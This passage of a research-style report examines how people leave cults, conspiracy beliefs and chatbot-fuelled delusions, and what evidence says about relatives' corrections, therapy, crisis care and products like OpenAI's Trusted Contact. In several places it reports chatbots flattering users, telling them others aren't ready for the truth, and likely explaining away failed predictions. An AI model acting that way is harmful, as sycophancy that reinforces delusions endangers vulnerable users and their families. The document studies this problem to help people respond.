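Relatives of the leaders may have believed more strongly from the start, so family ties may not explain the whole difference. But ordinary voluntary organisations show a similar pattern, losing members at the edge of the group faster than those at its centre. Members at the edge have fewer ties inside the group and more outside it, and the outside ties compete for their time and money.

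Leaving a group also becomes harder as people build a life around it, and someone who wants to go may have nowhere else to live. CREST's *Twist How Beliefs May Come and Go* notes that most groups have a high turnover, but that members who have married within the group, had children there or broken with old friends find it harder to leave.

The sociologist Stuart Wright studied the decision to leave by comparing 45 people who had left three groups of their own accord with 45 who had stayed. He drew 15 leavers each from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement and the Children of God. He identified four main reasons for leaving:

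- The member's isolation from the outside world broke down.
- The member formed an exclusive relationship with another person.
- The group failed to transform the world as it had promised.
- The leaders' behaviour contradicted the group's ideals.

Two of these reasons involve relationships, and the other two involve conflicting evidence. The groups evidently regarded couples as a threat. *Dyadic Intimacy and Social Control in Three Cult Movements* (Wright, 1986) describes how all three prohibited exclusive relationships, which may have removed a competitor for members' loyalty. In another 1986 study, Wright and Piper found that parents' disapproval was the most important factor in explaining why a child left. This is some of the best evidence that relatives' objections can help, and it contradicts the view that other people can rarely change a member's mind.

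Dole (1991), in a review of Wright's *Leaving Cults*, points out serious weaknesses in its comparison of people who left with members who stayed. Wright found the leavers through campus advertisements and personal referrals, while the groups gave him access to the members who had stayed. He also did not report how long the leavers had been out. Dole believed in brainwashing, which Wright rejected, but the objections to the sampling don't depend on who was right.

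James Beckford's research in Britain suggests that changes of mind matter less in leaving. His interviews included 26 former members of the Unification Church. Most had left because of exhaustion, poor food, constant fundraising or harsh leaders rather than a change in their beliefs. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time, then left suddenly after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. A casual remark from an outsider could therefore prompt someone to leave, but only after months of hardship in which the outsider had played no part.

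These studies measure whether people left, not whether they stopped believing. Beckford's former members often had nightmares and frightening psychic experiences for months after leaving. Someone who leaves because of the food may still half expect divine punishment, just as a user who stops using a chatbot may still think it was conscious.

### Leaving alone, with counselling or by force

Many parents tried to force their children out of these groups rather than wait for them to leave. Ted Patrick, a California official whose son and nephew the Children of God had tried to recruit, coined the term "deprogramming" for this in 1971. In the version that became notorious, the parents and a paid deprogrammer seized the member, often in the street, held them in a private place and argued with them for days until they renounced the group. Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly helped by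 granting parents temporary legal control over their adult children. A California appeal court then restricted such orders.

*Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how voluntary exit counselling replaced forcible deprogramming. A relative contacts a counsellor, who teaches the family about the group and how it influences people. The family then tries to persuade the member to meet the counsellor, who aims to give them new information so that they reconsider. The member can end the conversation at any time. By 2002 a counsellor could cost $500 to $750 a day. Szimhart had worked as both a deprogrammer and an exit counsellor, so he was not a neutral observer of the change.

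Only small studies have measured success rates. Michael Langone surveyed 94 parents through a newspaper for critics of cults, and 62 of their children had gone through a forced deprogramming. The table lists his results alongside an informal count from Montreal and a small American study.

| Method | Cases | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deprogramming (Langone's survey) | 62 | 39 | 23 |
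| Deprogramming (Montreal) | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Exit counselling or deprogramming (small American study) | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Six of the 23 members whose deprogramming failed in Langone's survey later left voluntarily. None of the studies compared these members with similar people whose families did nothing. Most British recruits left within two years anyway, so some of the 39 members whose deprogramming succeeded might have left without help. But the former members in Langone's survey had spent an average of 28 months in their groups, so many had stayed longer than the typical recruit. Langone warned that some deprogrammings may have worked because they revived family feeling, or because the member was already about to leave.

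In a larger survey, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman questioned more than 400 former members. Those who had been deprogrammed took an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others. The survey can't show that deprogramming sped up recovery, because it left out everyone who went back to the group after a deprogramming. It therefore compared only the successes of deprogramming with all kinds of voluntary leavers.

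The harms of deprogramming are easier to establish. Abducting an adult is a crime in most countries, and ten of the 62 deprogrammings in Langone's survey led to lawsuits. When a deprogramming failed, the member often returned to the group more committed. Many groups had taught their members to expect persecution, and being kidnapped by their own parents seemed to prove the group right. One parent told Langone that the group had treated her son like a hero for resisting. In 1991, an attempt to deprogram Jason Scott, a young American, failed, and the resulting civil case bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, a national organisation. Kent and Szimhart think the case almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America.

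Force may not have been what made deprogramming work. In what may be the only academic study of a deprogramming as it happened, Steve Dubrow-Eichel observed five days of conversation with a Hare Krishna member. He saw brief coercion at the start, none afterwards, and very little confrontation. The conversations resembled teaching and therapy. Kent and Szimhart cite research suggesting that deprogrammers found voluntary methods often just as successful, and less damaging to the family when they failed. Dubrow-Eichel's single successful case cannot prove that persuasion alone would have been enough, since the member might never have sat down to talk without being held there.

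Most former members probably had neither kind of help. In Langone's (2005) survey of 308 former members of 101 groups, 60% had left without outside intervention, 13% after a deprogramming and 9% because the group threw them out. About 70% of the people in Conway and Siegelman's sample had been deprogrammed, because many of them were found through organisations with close links to deprogramming. How important intervention seems therefore depends largely on how researchers find former members.

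How former members remember the group also varies with how they left. According to Barker, those who left voluntarily condemn it much less than those who were deprogrammed. In Wright's sample of voluntary leavers, 67% felt "wiser for the experience" and only 9% felt duped or brainwashed. The difference may arise because deprogrammers taught people to see their past as brainwashing, or because parents intervened in the worst cases.

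### Former believers in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy communities are closer to chatbot use in some ways, because people can join from home and leave by closing a browser tab. For *Learning from the Ex-Believers* (2023), Engel and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had believed in more than 12 conspiracy theories between them. Recommended content and contact with other believers online had deepened their beliefs. Many described feeling depressed, distrustful, anxious and isolated while they believed.

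Some interviewees began to doubt when they noticed inconsistencies in the theory, and others when they saw hostile and antisocial behaviour among fellow believers. Online recovery communities helped afterwards by offering empathy from others who had believed the same things. Members of the Human Line Project say the same about their group, and the interviewees are a similarly selected sample.

The second source of doubt probably matters less with a chatbot. A conspiracy forum contains rude, cruel and obviously unreliable people, and a newcomer may start to have doubts about the other members. A sycophantic chatbot is always patient and polite, so its user might not have this experience, which helps some conspiracy believers leave, even though the chatbot's claims are no more consistent than the forum's.

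RNZ's *'I was quite embarrassed'* describes how an inconsistency led Jadeja, a man from Sydney, to stop believing in QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a powerful group of child abusers. Jadeja had believed it for two years. He took Trump's use of a particular phrase as evidence for the theory, and decided that if someone could debunk this, "then that's it". He quickly found a video of Trump using the same phrase on several other occasions, and within minutes he realised that he had been misled.

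Like Brooks with his second question to Gemini, Jadeja chose the test himself and decided beforehand what would count against the belief. He had also begun to doubt before he searched. The video was decisive, but it might have had no effect if a relative had sent it to him a year earlier.

In interviews and other accounts covered by PsyPost's *QAnon casualties*, belief in QAnon reduced communication with loved ones and often ended relationships. QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for people affected by the theory, had 158,000 members when RNZ reported on it, but that figure includes onlookers and doesn't show how many families tried to intervene. Former followers told the Associated Press that leaving was like kicking a drug habit, according to PBS's *Checked by reality, some QAnon supporters seek a way out*. If the comparison is right, evidence may end the belief for some people but leave others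 wanting to go back.

### A prophecy that failed

Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, believers who had waited together kept their faith and began seeking converts, while those who faced the failure alone mostly gave up their faith. The book explains this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. It argues that support from fellow believers let people reduce this discomfort without giving up the belief.

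If having people around who agree is enough to keep someone believing something that has been plainly disproved, a chatbot that is always available could do the same for an isolated user.

But the story is probably wrong. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that Martin recanted, her group broke up and its attempts to win converts stopped. Kelly, an independent researcher, also examined newspapers of the time, one author's original notes and the later lives of those involved, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He found that the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed. The original researchers had also interfered with what they were studying. Their undercover observers took part in the group, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. So the believers who stayed together had researchers among them, some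 of whom only pretended to believe.

The contrast between believers who were together and those who were alone was weak evidence even in the book's own account, because it rested on a few dozen people at most, and those who gathered at Martin's house were probably the most committed to begin with. If the whole group soon dissolved, being together did not keep members believing the prophecy for long. Martin, however, later led another spiritual movement as Sister Thedra, so she could give up one prediction and keep her wider beliefs.

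*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) had already challenged the common view that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. It examined several such movements, including the Millerites, who expected Christ's return in the 1840s. That leaves a more modest version of Festinger's claim, that ties to fellow believers make people less likely to leave. Stark and Bainbridge's figures support this version independently of *When Prophecy Fails*.

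Kelly's work makes it more plausible that a failed prediction can end a chatbot user's belief even when the user has support for it. Micky Small's spiral ended this way when the soulmate she had been promised never came. But many spirals involve no prediction that could fail so clearly. The belief that a chatbot is secretly conscious, for example, doesn't imply that anything will happen by a particular date.

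### No community to lose

Someone who leaves a high-control group may lose their friends, home and marriage on the same day. The dropout rate among leaders' relatives is low because they have such ties to lose. A chatbot user who stops loses a source of attention but usually no community, unless they have joined a forum built around such beliefs. If ties to other members were the only thing keeping people in a belief, most chatbot users should find it easy to leave. Users who stay even as their marriage breaks down must have another reason, such as attachment to the chatbot or the sense of importance that the belief gives them.

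The groups Wright studied discouraged exclusive relationships that competed with the group. With chatbots, the roles may be reversed, because a married user's exclusive relationship with a chatbot can compete with the family. A new friendship or romance might draw the user away from the chatbot, as love affairs drew members out of communes, but nobody has tested this.

The high turnover in the Unification Church is a poor guide to how many chatbot spirals end by themselves. Work and discomfort often wore out the former members Beckford studied, but chatbot users don't have to raise funds or put up with bad food. They can exhaust themselves by losing sleep, but this may strengthen a delusion, whereas exhaustion in a commune made people want to go home.

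The backlash against force depends less on having a community. A group can prepare its members to expect persecution, while a chatbot can give a similar explanation after the family has acted, as AlisS did for Etienne Brisson's relative in hospital. Parents who take away an adult child's phone could therefore provoke the same defiance that deprogrammers met. The British patient did recover after his family restricted his laptop use, but other things changed at the same time.

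Doubt that begins with an inconsistency should carry over best to chatbot users, because it doesn't require a quarrel with a community. The former members Wright studied, the people Engel and colleagues interviewed, and several former chatbot users all describe doubt of this kind. But nearly all these accounts are retrospective, and Barker warns that stories of joining and leaving become more selective over time. A discovery makes a better story than months of growing tired of a belief, so people may remember the discovery as more decisive than it was. Former chatbot users often still have their conversations, so researchers could compare the turning point a person remembers with what that person wrote that week. This was rarely possible with former cult members.

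## How the manner of pushback changes the result

Relatives of someone in a spiral usually can't wait for that person to discover an inconsistency alone, so they need to know what to say and whether the wrong words could make the person more certain. Researchers have run many experiments on correcting ordinary false beliefs, and clinicians have run fewer trials with people who have delusions. For ordinary beliefs, the content of a correction matters more than its tone. The manner of the conversation seems to matter more once a belief is firmly held or a relationship is strained.

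### Correcting an ordinary false belief

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled the results of 75 studies of false claims about science and seemed to show that corrections barely work. The average effect of debunking was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) traced this result to the way the analysis had combined two kinds of comparison.

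Some experiments measure how much a correction helps by comparing people who saw a false claim and then a correction with people who saw only the claim. Others measure how much of the claim's influence remains by comparing corrected people with people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave the remaining influence a minus sign and averaged it with the benefit of correction, so a correction that removes half of a false claim's influence scores zero.

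In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the combined measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate a false belief rather than only reduce it. They estimate the effect of correction alone at 0.39, which means that about 65% of people who saw a correction would believe the claim less than the average person who did not. The true effect may be smaller, because studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published literature.

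Conspiracy beliefs are harder to shift. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled results from 27,996 people and found an average effect of only 0.16, though individual results varied widely. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* that direct fact-checking and alternative explanations did better than most other methods.

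Adding an alternative explanation can make an otherwise useless correction work. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* counted how often participants still referred to false information after different corrections, and compared them with people who received no correction.

| Correction | Alternative explanation | Reduction in references to the false information |
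|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 2.5 |
| Direct | No | 1.9 |
| Vague | Yes | 2.5 |
| Vague | No | 0 |

A user in a spiral needs another explanation for why a well-informed machine would call an idea revolutionary, and a vague correction such as "That can't be right" doesn't provide one. The Human Line Project's support group offers one by showing newcomers that chatbots have praised dozens of other people in the same words.

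Tone appears to matter much less. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites evidence that rude, affirming and neutral corrections work equally well. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, also conclude that style has a minimal effect. But these findings concern social media, where a reader can accept a fact from a rude commenter and never meet them again. Tone may matter more between spouses, because a wife who humiliates her husband over his theory has to raise the subject with him again the next day.

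### How long a correction lasts

Even a successful correction may wear off. In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect was gone within two weeks. Simple reminders of the correction made the effect last significantly longer.

Other results are more encouraging. The APA cites experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom as evidence that fact-checks work across cultures. Most of the effects in those experiments were still present more than two weeks later. The AI dialogues about conspiracy theories still had an effect after two months, possibly because they addressed each person's own reasons for believing them.

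People may also return to a false belief because they forget the correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people later recognised that the headline had been corrected. A friend and the user could therefore write down the original belief and what they found when they checked it.

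The benefit of a correction probably lasts less than two weeks for chatbot users, because someone who goes back to a sycophantic chatbot the same evening could lose it by morning. A friend will probably need to raise the subject several times.

### Whether corrections backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the backfire effect, in which correcting someone makes them more certain of their belief. This widely known idea owes much to an earlier study, published in 2010 by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction.

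A correction might also backfire because it has to mention the false claim, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested this on 1,156 people with corrections of claims they had never heard. One invented news report said that a footballer would miss a match, and some readers were also told that the reason was not a failed drug test. Mentioning the test did not make readers more likely to suspect drugs, either immediately or a week later.

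In a third experiment, Prike and colleagues chose stories that would make readers suspicious of the correction, and found mixed signs of a backfire. Relatives of a chatbot user can be fairly confident that expressing doubt won't strengthen the belief if the user trusts them, but less confident if the chatbot has spent weeks telling the user that other people are not ready for the truth.

A correction can also make behaviour worse without strengthening the belief. For *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* (2021), researchers replied publicly with fact-check links to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The corrected users then retweeted lower-quality, more partisan and more abusive material, though their original tweets did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that a public correction shifts attention from accuracy to social concerns. If so, a relative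 may do better to correct a chatbot user in private than at a family dinner, although the experiment did not test private corrections.

### Friends, strangers and experts

Friends seem to be better than strangers at getting people to admit a mistake. Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber (2018) examined 229 Twitter exchanges in which one user shared a falsehood, another corrected it and the first replied. Poynter (2017) reports that people accepted 73% of the corrections from friends and 39% of those from strangers. "Friends" here were users who followed each other, and they may never have met.

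In Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*, Margolin explains the difference by saying that people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends but care less about what strangers think. That motive makes the result harder to interpret, because someone who wants to save face may concede a point without changing their mind. Allan Brooks, for example, played down his theory in front of his brother but went on believing it.

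The 229 exchanges also leave out everyone who ignored a correction, as most people do. *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (Hannak, Margolin and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of about 1,600 fact-checks on Twitter, found that people were over three times as likely to respond to a correction from a friend as to one from someone else. But friends made only about 30% of the corrections, and they may have chosen people and topics for which they expected a good reception.

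Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of a social tie from such choices. Automated accounts posing as Democrats or Republicans corrected Twitter users who had shared false political stories. Some of these accounts had followed the user and liked three of their tweets a day earlier. When the account and the user supported the same party, this earlier contact raised the share of users who engaged with the correction by 6.6 percentage points.

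Most of the additional responses resisted the correction. Negative responses rose by 5.2 points, while positive ones rose by 1.4, which could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to show that the tie provoked resistance more than acceptance. Mosleh, one of the researchers, recommends in *How can we encourage engagement with online fact-checking?* that people build a little rapport before they correct someone. The results support this as a way to get an answer, which at least starts a conversation, but not yet as a way to change a belief. The experiment also tested day-old Twitter contacts, a much weaker tie than a close relative such as a sister.

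The evidence favoring experts is similarly mixed. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that experts correct health misinformation better than other people do, and that false claims are harder to correct when they came from family or colleagues. But comparisons between studies can mislead, because experts may also give longer and better explanations. When researchers change only the name attached to a message, the source matters less. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users corrected a claim about equally well.

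Altay and colleagues tested ordinary users' corrections on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw false posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment debunking them. The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and many of the reductions were not statistically significant. A link to a news organisation's fact-check did not clearly help, although participants saw only a preview and could not open it.

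Citing an expert therefore adds little unless the expert's reasons are included. A friend is more likely to get the user to listen, but an expert, such as a physicist, is more likely to find the error.

### Why contradiction often fails with delusions

None of these experiments selected people with delusions, whom clinicians have long advised against contradicting directly. In *Resist the negation reflex*, Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016) try to explain why contradiction fails and why therapists do it anyway. They argue that a patient's delusion unsettles the therapist's own belief in a stable reality, so the therapist feels compelled to deny the delusion. The denial then provokes reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom when it seems threatened, which gives the patient a reason to keep the belief that is unrelated to the evidence.

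This argument is a theory, not a trial result. It seems likely to apply even more to relatives, who have more at stake than a therapist. A husband whose wife says spirits speak to her through ChatGPT may contradict her partly because he is frightened.

Mental health workers have traditionally learned not to argue with a delusion and not to reinforce it. Lakeman (2003), in *Responding to disturbing beliefs*, objects that this leaves them very few ways to respond. Changing the subject or ignoring the remark may avoid strengthening the delusion, but it may also leave the patient feeling unheard and more alone. A chatbot user who feels this way could find the chatbot's attention more attractive.

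Research on ordinary beliefs gives more support to indirect methods. In *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it*, Calabrese and Albarracín (2023) gave people false claims against genetically modified foods. Some participants then read corrections, while others read about the advantages of such foods. Both approaches reduced opposition equally. The second approach differed from changing the subject because it gave people new information relevant to their decision.

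A relative could do something similar without discussing the delusion. If a user wants to quit a job to work on a theory, the relative can talk about what the job pays for and how much the user once liked it. This might prevent a harmful decision even if the user is still certain of the theory.

### Examining the evidence together

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis takes a middle course between contradicting a delusion and avoiding the subject. *Cognitive therapy for delusions in schizophrenia* (2004) describes how particular techniques follow from psychological models of delusions. In many of these models, a delusion is the person's explanation for a puzzling or frightening experience, so the therapist helps the person look for other explanations for it.

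The order of the steps in therapy for delusions matters. UNC School of Medicine's *Delusions Roadmap* puts assessment, building engagement and teaching about symptoms before the techniques for working on the belief. The therapist first asks how the belief began and what it means to the patient, who may rate their conviction from 0 to 100. The two then list the evidence for and against the belief and consider other explanations. Finally, they may agree on an experiment and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. A patient who thinks that strangers on a bus are following him might predict that they will all get off at his stop, then ride the bus and count how many do.

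Three meta-analyses give a fair idea of how well therapy for delusions works. Van der Gaag, Valmaggia and Smit (2014) and Turner and colleagues (2020) studied therapy tailored to each patient, and Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015) examined whether the benefit lasts.

| Analysis | Comparison | Effect on delusions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Gaag and colleagues | All control conditions | 0.36 |
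| Van der Gaag and colleagues | Trials whose assessors did not know who had received the therapy | 0.24 |
| Turner and colleagues | All control conditions | 0.37 |
| Mehl and colleagues | Usual care, at the end of therapy | 0.27 |
| Mehl and colleagues | Usual care, about 47 weeks later | 0.25 |
| Mehl and colleagues | Other psychological treatments | 0.16, not significant |

These benefits are modest, and most patients were also taking medication. The usual measures of delusions combine conviction with preoccupation and distress, so a patient can score better while remaining just as certain. The therapy also did not do significantly better than other psychological treatments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from examining evidence and how much from regular meetings with an attentive person.

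The Oxford psychologist Daniel Freeman treats persecutory delusions by helping patients learn that they are safe (*Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, 2026). In 2021, he and his colleagues reported a trial of 130 patients whose delusions had persisted despite treatment. Some received his programme, which addresses problems such as worry and poor sleep and has patients test their fears in everyday situations. The others received befriending, or friendly conversation with a therapist. At the end of treatment, conviction in the delusions was 10.7 points lower on a 100-point scale in the programme group than in the befriending group.

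Some of the best evidence about human contact and delusions comes from a trial in which company alone was less effective than company combined with new experiences that contradicted the belief. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much company alone helped.

Many chatbot users have less reason than Freeman's patients to hope that they are wrong. Being wrong would be good news for a man who believes that his neighbours want to kill him, but a man who believes that he has revolutionised physics would lose something by finding out, and he may have no interest in looking for another explanation. Relatives also lack a therapist's training and can't end the conversation after an hour, as a therapist can.

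### Critical families and relapse

Relatives can do harm even when they are right that a belief is false. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied "expressed emotion", a measure of how relatives speak about a patient. They usually interview a relative alone, count critical remarks, and rate hostility and emotional over-involvement, such as extreme self-sacrifice. They classify families with high scores as having high expressed emotion.

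Butzlaff and Hooley (1998) combined 27 studies of people with schizophrenia and found a correlation of about 0.3 between relapse and high expressed emotion, which means that relatives are highly critical or over-involved. This corresponds roughly to relapse rates of 65% in such families and 35% in others. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues associated critical comments with about twice the odds of relapse, and warmth with lower odds.

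The association doesn't prove that criticism causes relapse, because sicker patients may draw more criticism. Trials of family interventions provide better evidence. In these programmes, relatives learn about the illness and practise solving problems and talking with less blame, often together with the patient. Pharoah and colleagues (2010) combined 32 trials and found that the programmes reduced the risk of relapse by about 45%, though they warned that poor trial methods may have exaggerated the benefit. A British trial by Garety and colleagues (2008) found no effect on relapse, possibly because few of the patients with carers relapsed at all.

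Researchers in this field usually define relapse as a return or worsening of symptoms, not as stronger belief. Much of the criticism they record is about everyday conduct, such as a son staying in bed all day. A mother can therefore doubt her son's belief without counting as a critical parent in these studies. The findings are a reason to avoid contempt, blame and constant argument, but they don't justify pretending to agree.

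### Conversations without judgement

Political campaigners have tested a gentler form of pushback, called deep canvassing, on a large scale. A canvasser knocks on a stranger's door, asks for their views on a divisive subject and listens without judging. Both then tell related stories from their own lives, such as a time when someone treated them unfairly.

Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. In the first, conversations that used only arguments did not change attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that also included a non-judgemental exchange of stories produced a very small change (0.08 standard deviations) that lasted at least four months.

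This seems to conflict with the AI debunking experiments, in which facts produced most of the effect and friendliness added little. The results probably differ because the researchers were trying to change different things. A document can contradict a claim about the Kennedy assassination, but it usually can't contradict a person's feelings about immigrants. Beliefs formed with a chatbot often combine a factual claim with a new view of oneself. Evidence may persuade someone that their formula doesn't work, while patient listening may help more with their feeling that they were nobody before they discovered it.

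### Three replies to a world-changing discovery

Suppose a man tells his wife that a chatbot has confirmed his formula for predicting earthquakes, and that he wants to quit his job to develop it. She knows nothing about seismology, so she can't check the formula.

She could tell him that the formula is nonsense. Research on backfire suggests that this alone probably won't make him more certain. But the correction is vague and offers no alternative explanation, and corrections like that had no effect in the experiment on references to false information. If Arnold and Vakhrusheva are right, he will also defend the formula because he feels pressed to give it up. He may then stop telling her about it, and she would lose the chance to object later.

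She could instead congratulate him. This would avoid an argument that evening, but it would probably leave him more certain than criticism would, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. She would also find it harder to object when he resigns.

A third reply takes no position on the discovery. She could say that she sees how much work he has put in, that she can't tell whether the formula is right, and that she is afraid of losing his salary. This expresses worry without the contempt that predicts relapse in families. She could then ask what result would convince him that the formula was wrong. The question leaves the judgement to him, so it should provoke less reactance. It also makes him think about evidence against the formula before anyone presents it.

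They would still need an outside test that the formula could fail. An earthquake of magnitude 5 is almost certain to strike in or near Japan next month, so predicting one would not show that the formula works. He could write down ten predictions, each with a small area, a narrow range of dates and a minimum magnitude. A seismologist or a statistics teacher could estimate how many would come true by luck. After a month, the couple would compare the predictions with public earthquake records. He would keep his job in the meantime.

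This procedure borrows from the experiments used in cognitive behavioural therapy and resembles the test that led Jadeja to leave QAnon. The couple should agree not to ask the chatbot what the results mean, because it could probably explain away every failed prediction. She should also expect to remind him of the test, since the effect of a single conversation may fade within two weeks.

The test might not persuade him. He might say the formula needs one more adjustment, which is reasonable once but not after every failure. Some beliefs can't be tested this way. If he thought the chatbot was conscious, his wife might do better to talk about his sleep, their money and how he plans to spend his time.

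Nobody has run a trial that compares these three replies. The evidence for the third comes from studies that each tested a part of it, mostly in people who neither used chatbots nor had delusions.

### What clinicians advise relatives

No trial has tested the current advice for relatives of chatbot users. A reporter for 404 Media looked for guidance on talking to a friend caught in a belief loop with a chatbot and found no handbook or programme. The mental health experts she consulted recommended careful compassion. Hart notes that clinicians have no clear treatment protocol either. They are extrapolating from their experience with psychosis.

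Relatives can start by watching for the changes listed by the clinicians who spoke to Hart: shifts in mood, sleep and social behaviour, growing preoccupation with fringe ideas, and excessive time with any AI system. A relative doesn't have to decide whether the belief is a delusion, because a user who has stopped sleeping needs help either way. An expert interviewed by the National Academy of Medicine says that learning to tell a delusion from an unusual fringe idea is part of psychiatrists' years of training.

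Gadget Review's *AI Psychosis* recommends that relatives use the LEAP method (listen, empathise, agree, partner), which the psychologist Xavier Amador developed for people who don't recognise that they are ill. Relatives agree only when they can do so honestly, for instance that the user is exhausted or that the family has been arguing too much. The article suggests acknowledging how much the chatbot means to the user and then asking how the chatbot knows when they are offline. Gadget Review is a consumer technology site and a weak source, but the method fits the evidence against both contempt and false agreement.

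Clinicians also advise less contact with the chatbot. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, a podcast from the American Psychiatric Association's news service, Preda says a first response should focus on safety, clinical assessment and a pause in harmful AI use. Relatives usually have to negotiate the pause. Agreed limits, like those doctors reached with the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah, may be a better model for families than a ban.

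### When urgent care comes first

Some situations are too dangerous for a patient discussion of evidence. A relative should call the emergency services or take the person to an emergency department if any of these apply:

- The person talks about suicide or about hurting someone else, or hears voices that command it.
- The person is about to act on the belief in a dangerous way, for example by driving off to a remote place or confronting a supposed enemy.
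- The person has hardly slept for several days and is agitated, unusually energetic or confused.
- The person has stopped eating or drinking, or can no longer look after themselves or their children.

In the United States, people can also call or text the 988 crisis line, including when they are worried about someone else. A person who hears voices or holds a frightening new belief but is in no immediate danger still needs a medical assessment within days. Sudden confusion can have a physical cause, such as an infection or a drug, and longer delays in treating a first psychosis are associated with worse outcomes.

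Relatives don't need to win the argument before seeking help. The British patient's partner and a friend got him to hospital while he was still ignoring their advice. Someone who won't see a doctor about a delusion may agree to see one about insomnia or exhaustion. Relatives can also tell the staff what the chatbot has written.

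## Whether a product can bring other people in

Relatives can tell a doctor what a chatbot has written only if they know about the conversations. The company that runs the chatbot stores them, often for weeks before anyone at home notices a change. Some developers now use these conversations to alert a relative, show a helpline number or suggest a break.

| Feature | Trigger | Action | How it can fail |
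|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide | Short notice to one friend or relative | Delusions don't trigger it |
| Helpline referral | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Phone number or link | The user doesn't call |
| Suggestion to talk to a friend | Signs of distress | A line in the chatbot's reply | The user doesn't want to be a burden |
| Break reminder or session limit | Time spent | Pop-up, or the chat ends | The user dismisses it or opens another chatbot |
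| Parental alert | Signs of acute distress in a teenager's account | Notice to a parent | It covers only linked accounts |
| Group chat | The user invites someone | A friend can read and answer the chatbot's replies | A user who hides the belief invites nobody |

A company can easily count taps on a helpline button, but a tap doesn't show that the user spoke to a counsellor. Even a long conversation with a counsellor may leave a false belief unchanged. Studies of these features have measured clicks, loneliness or self-reported contact. None appears to have measured whether anyone became less certain of a delusion.

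The chatbot can't check whether contact took place either. In one conversation simulated by Kirgis and colleagues, the user told GPT-5 that they were calling the 988 crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, and finally that they had reached the hospital. The user kept typing throughout, and GPT-5 responded positively. A company that counted this as a successful referral would be relying entirely on the user's word.

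### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, is the most direct of these features because it sends a message to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

1. An adult with a personal account opens the settings and names one other adult. The feature is optional.
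2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation that explains the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this step in under an hour.
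5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It tells them that suicide came up and asks them to check in, but includes no details or transcripts.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

A delusion alone doesn't trigger an alert. A user could spend ten hours a day planning to free a chatbot they believe is conscious, and the contact would not be notified unless the user also talked about suicide. When OpenAI first mentioned the feature in early 2026, Futurism asked whether signs of mania or delusional beliefs would trigger an alert. The launch announcement named only self-harm, and the current help page mentions only suicide.

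The alert might still help people who are leaving a spiral. Allan Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his belief collapsed. An alert to a friend could have brought him company then, but it would have come too late to help him test the belief.

The contact also learns nothing about what the user believes. The wife of a user like James would have a reason to ask how he was, which is useful, but no particular reason to ask about the computer in the basement. He could reassure her about his mood without mentioning that he thought the chatbot was alive.

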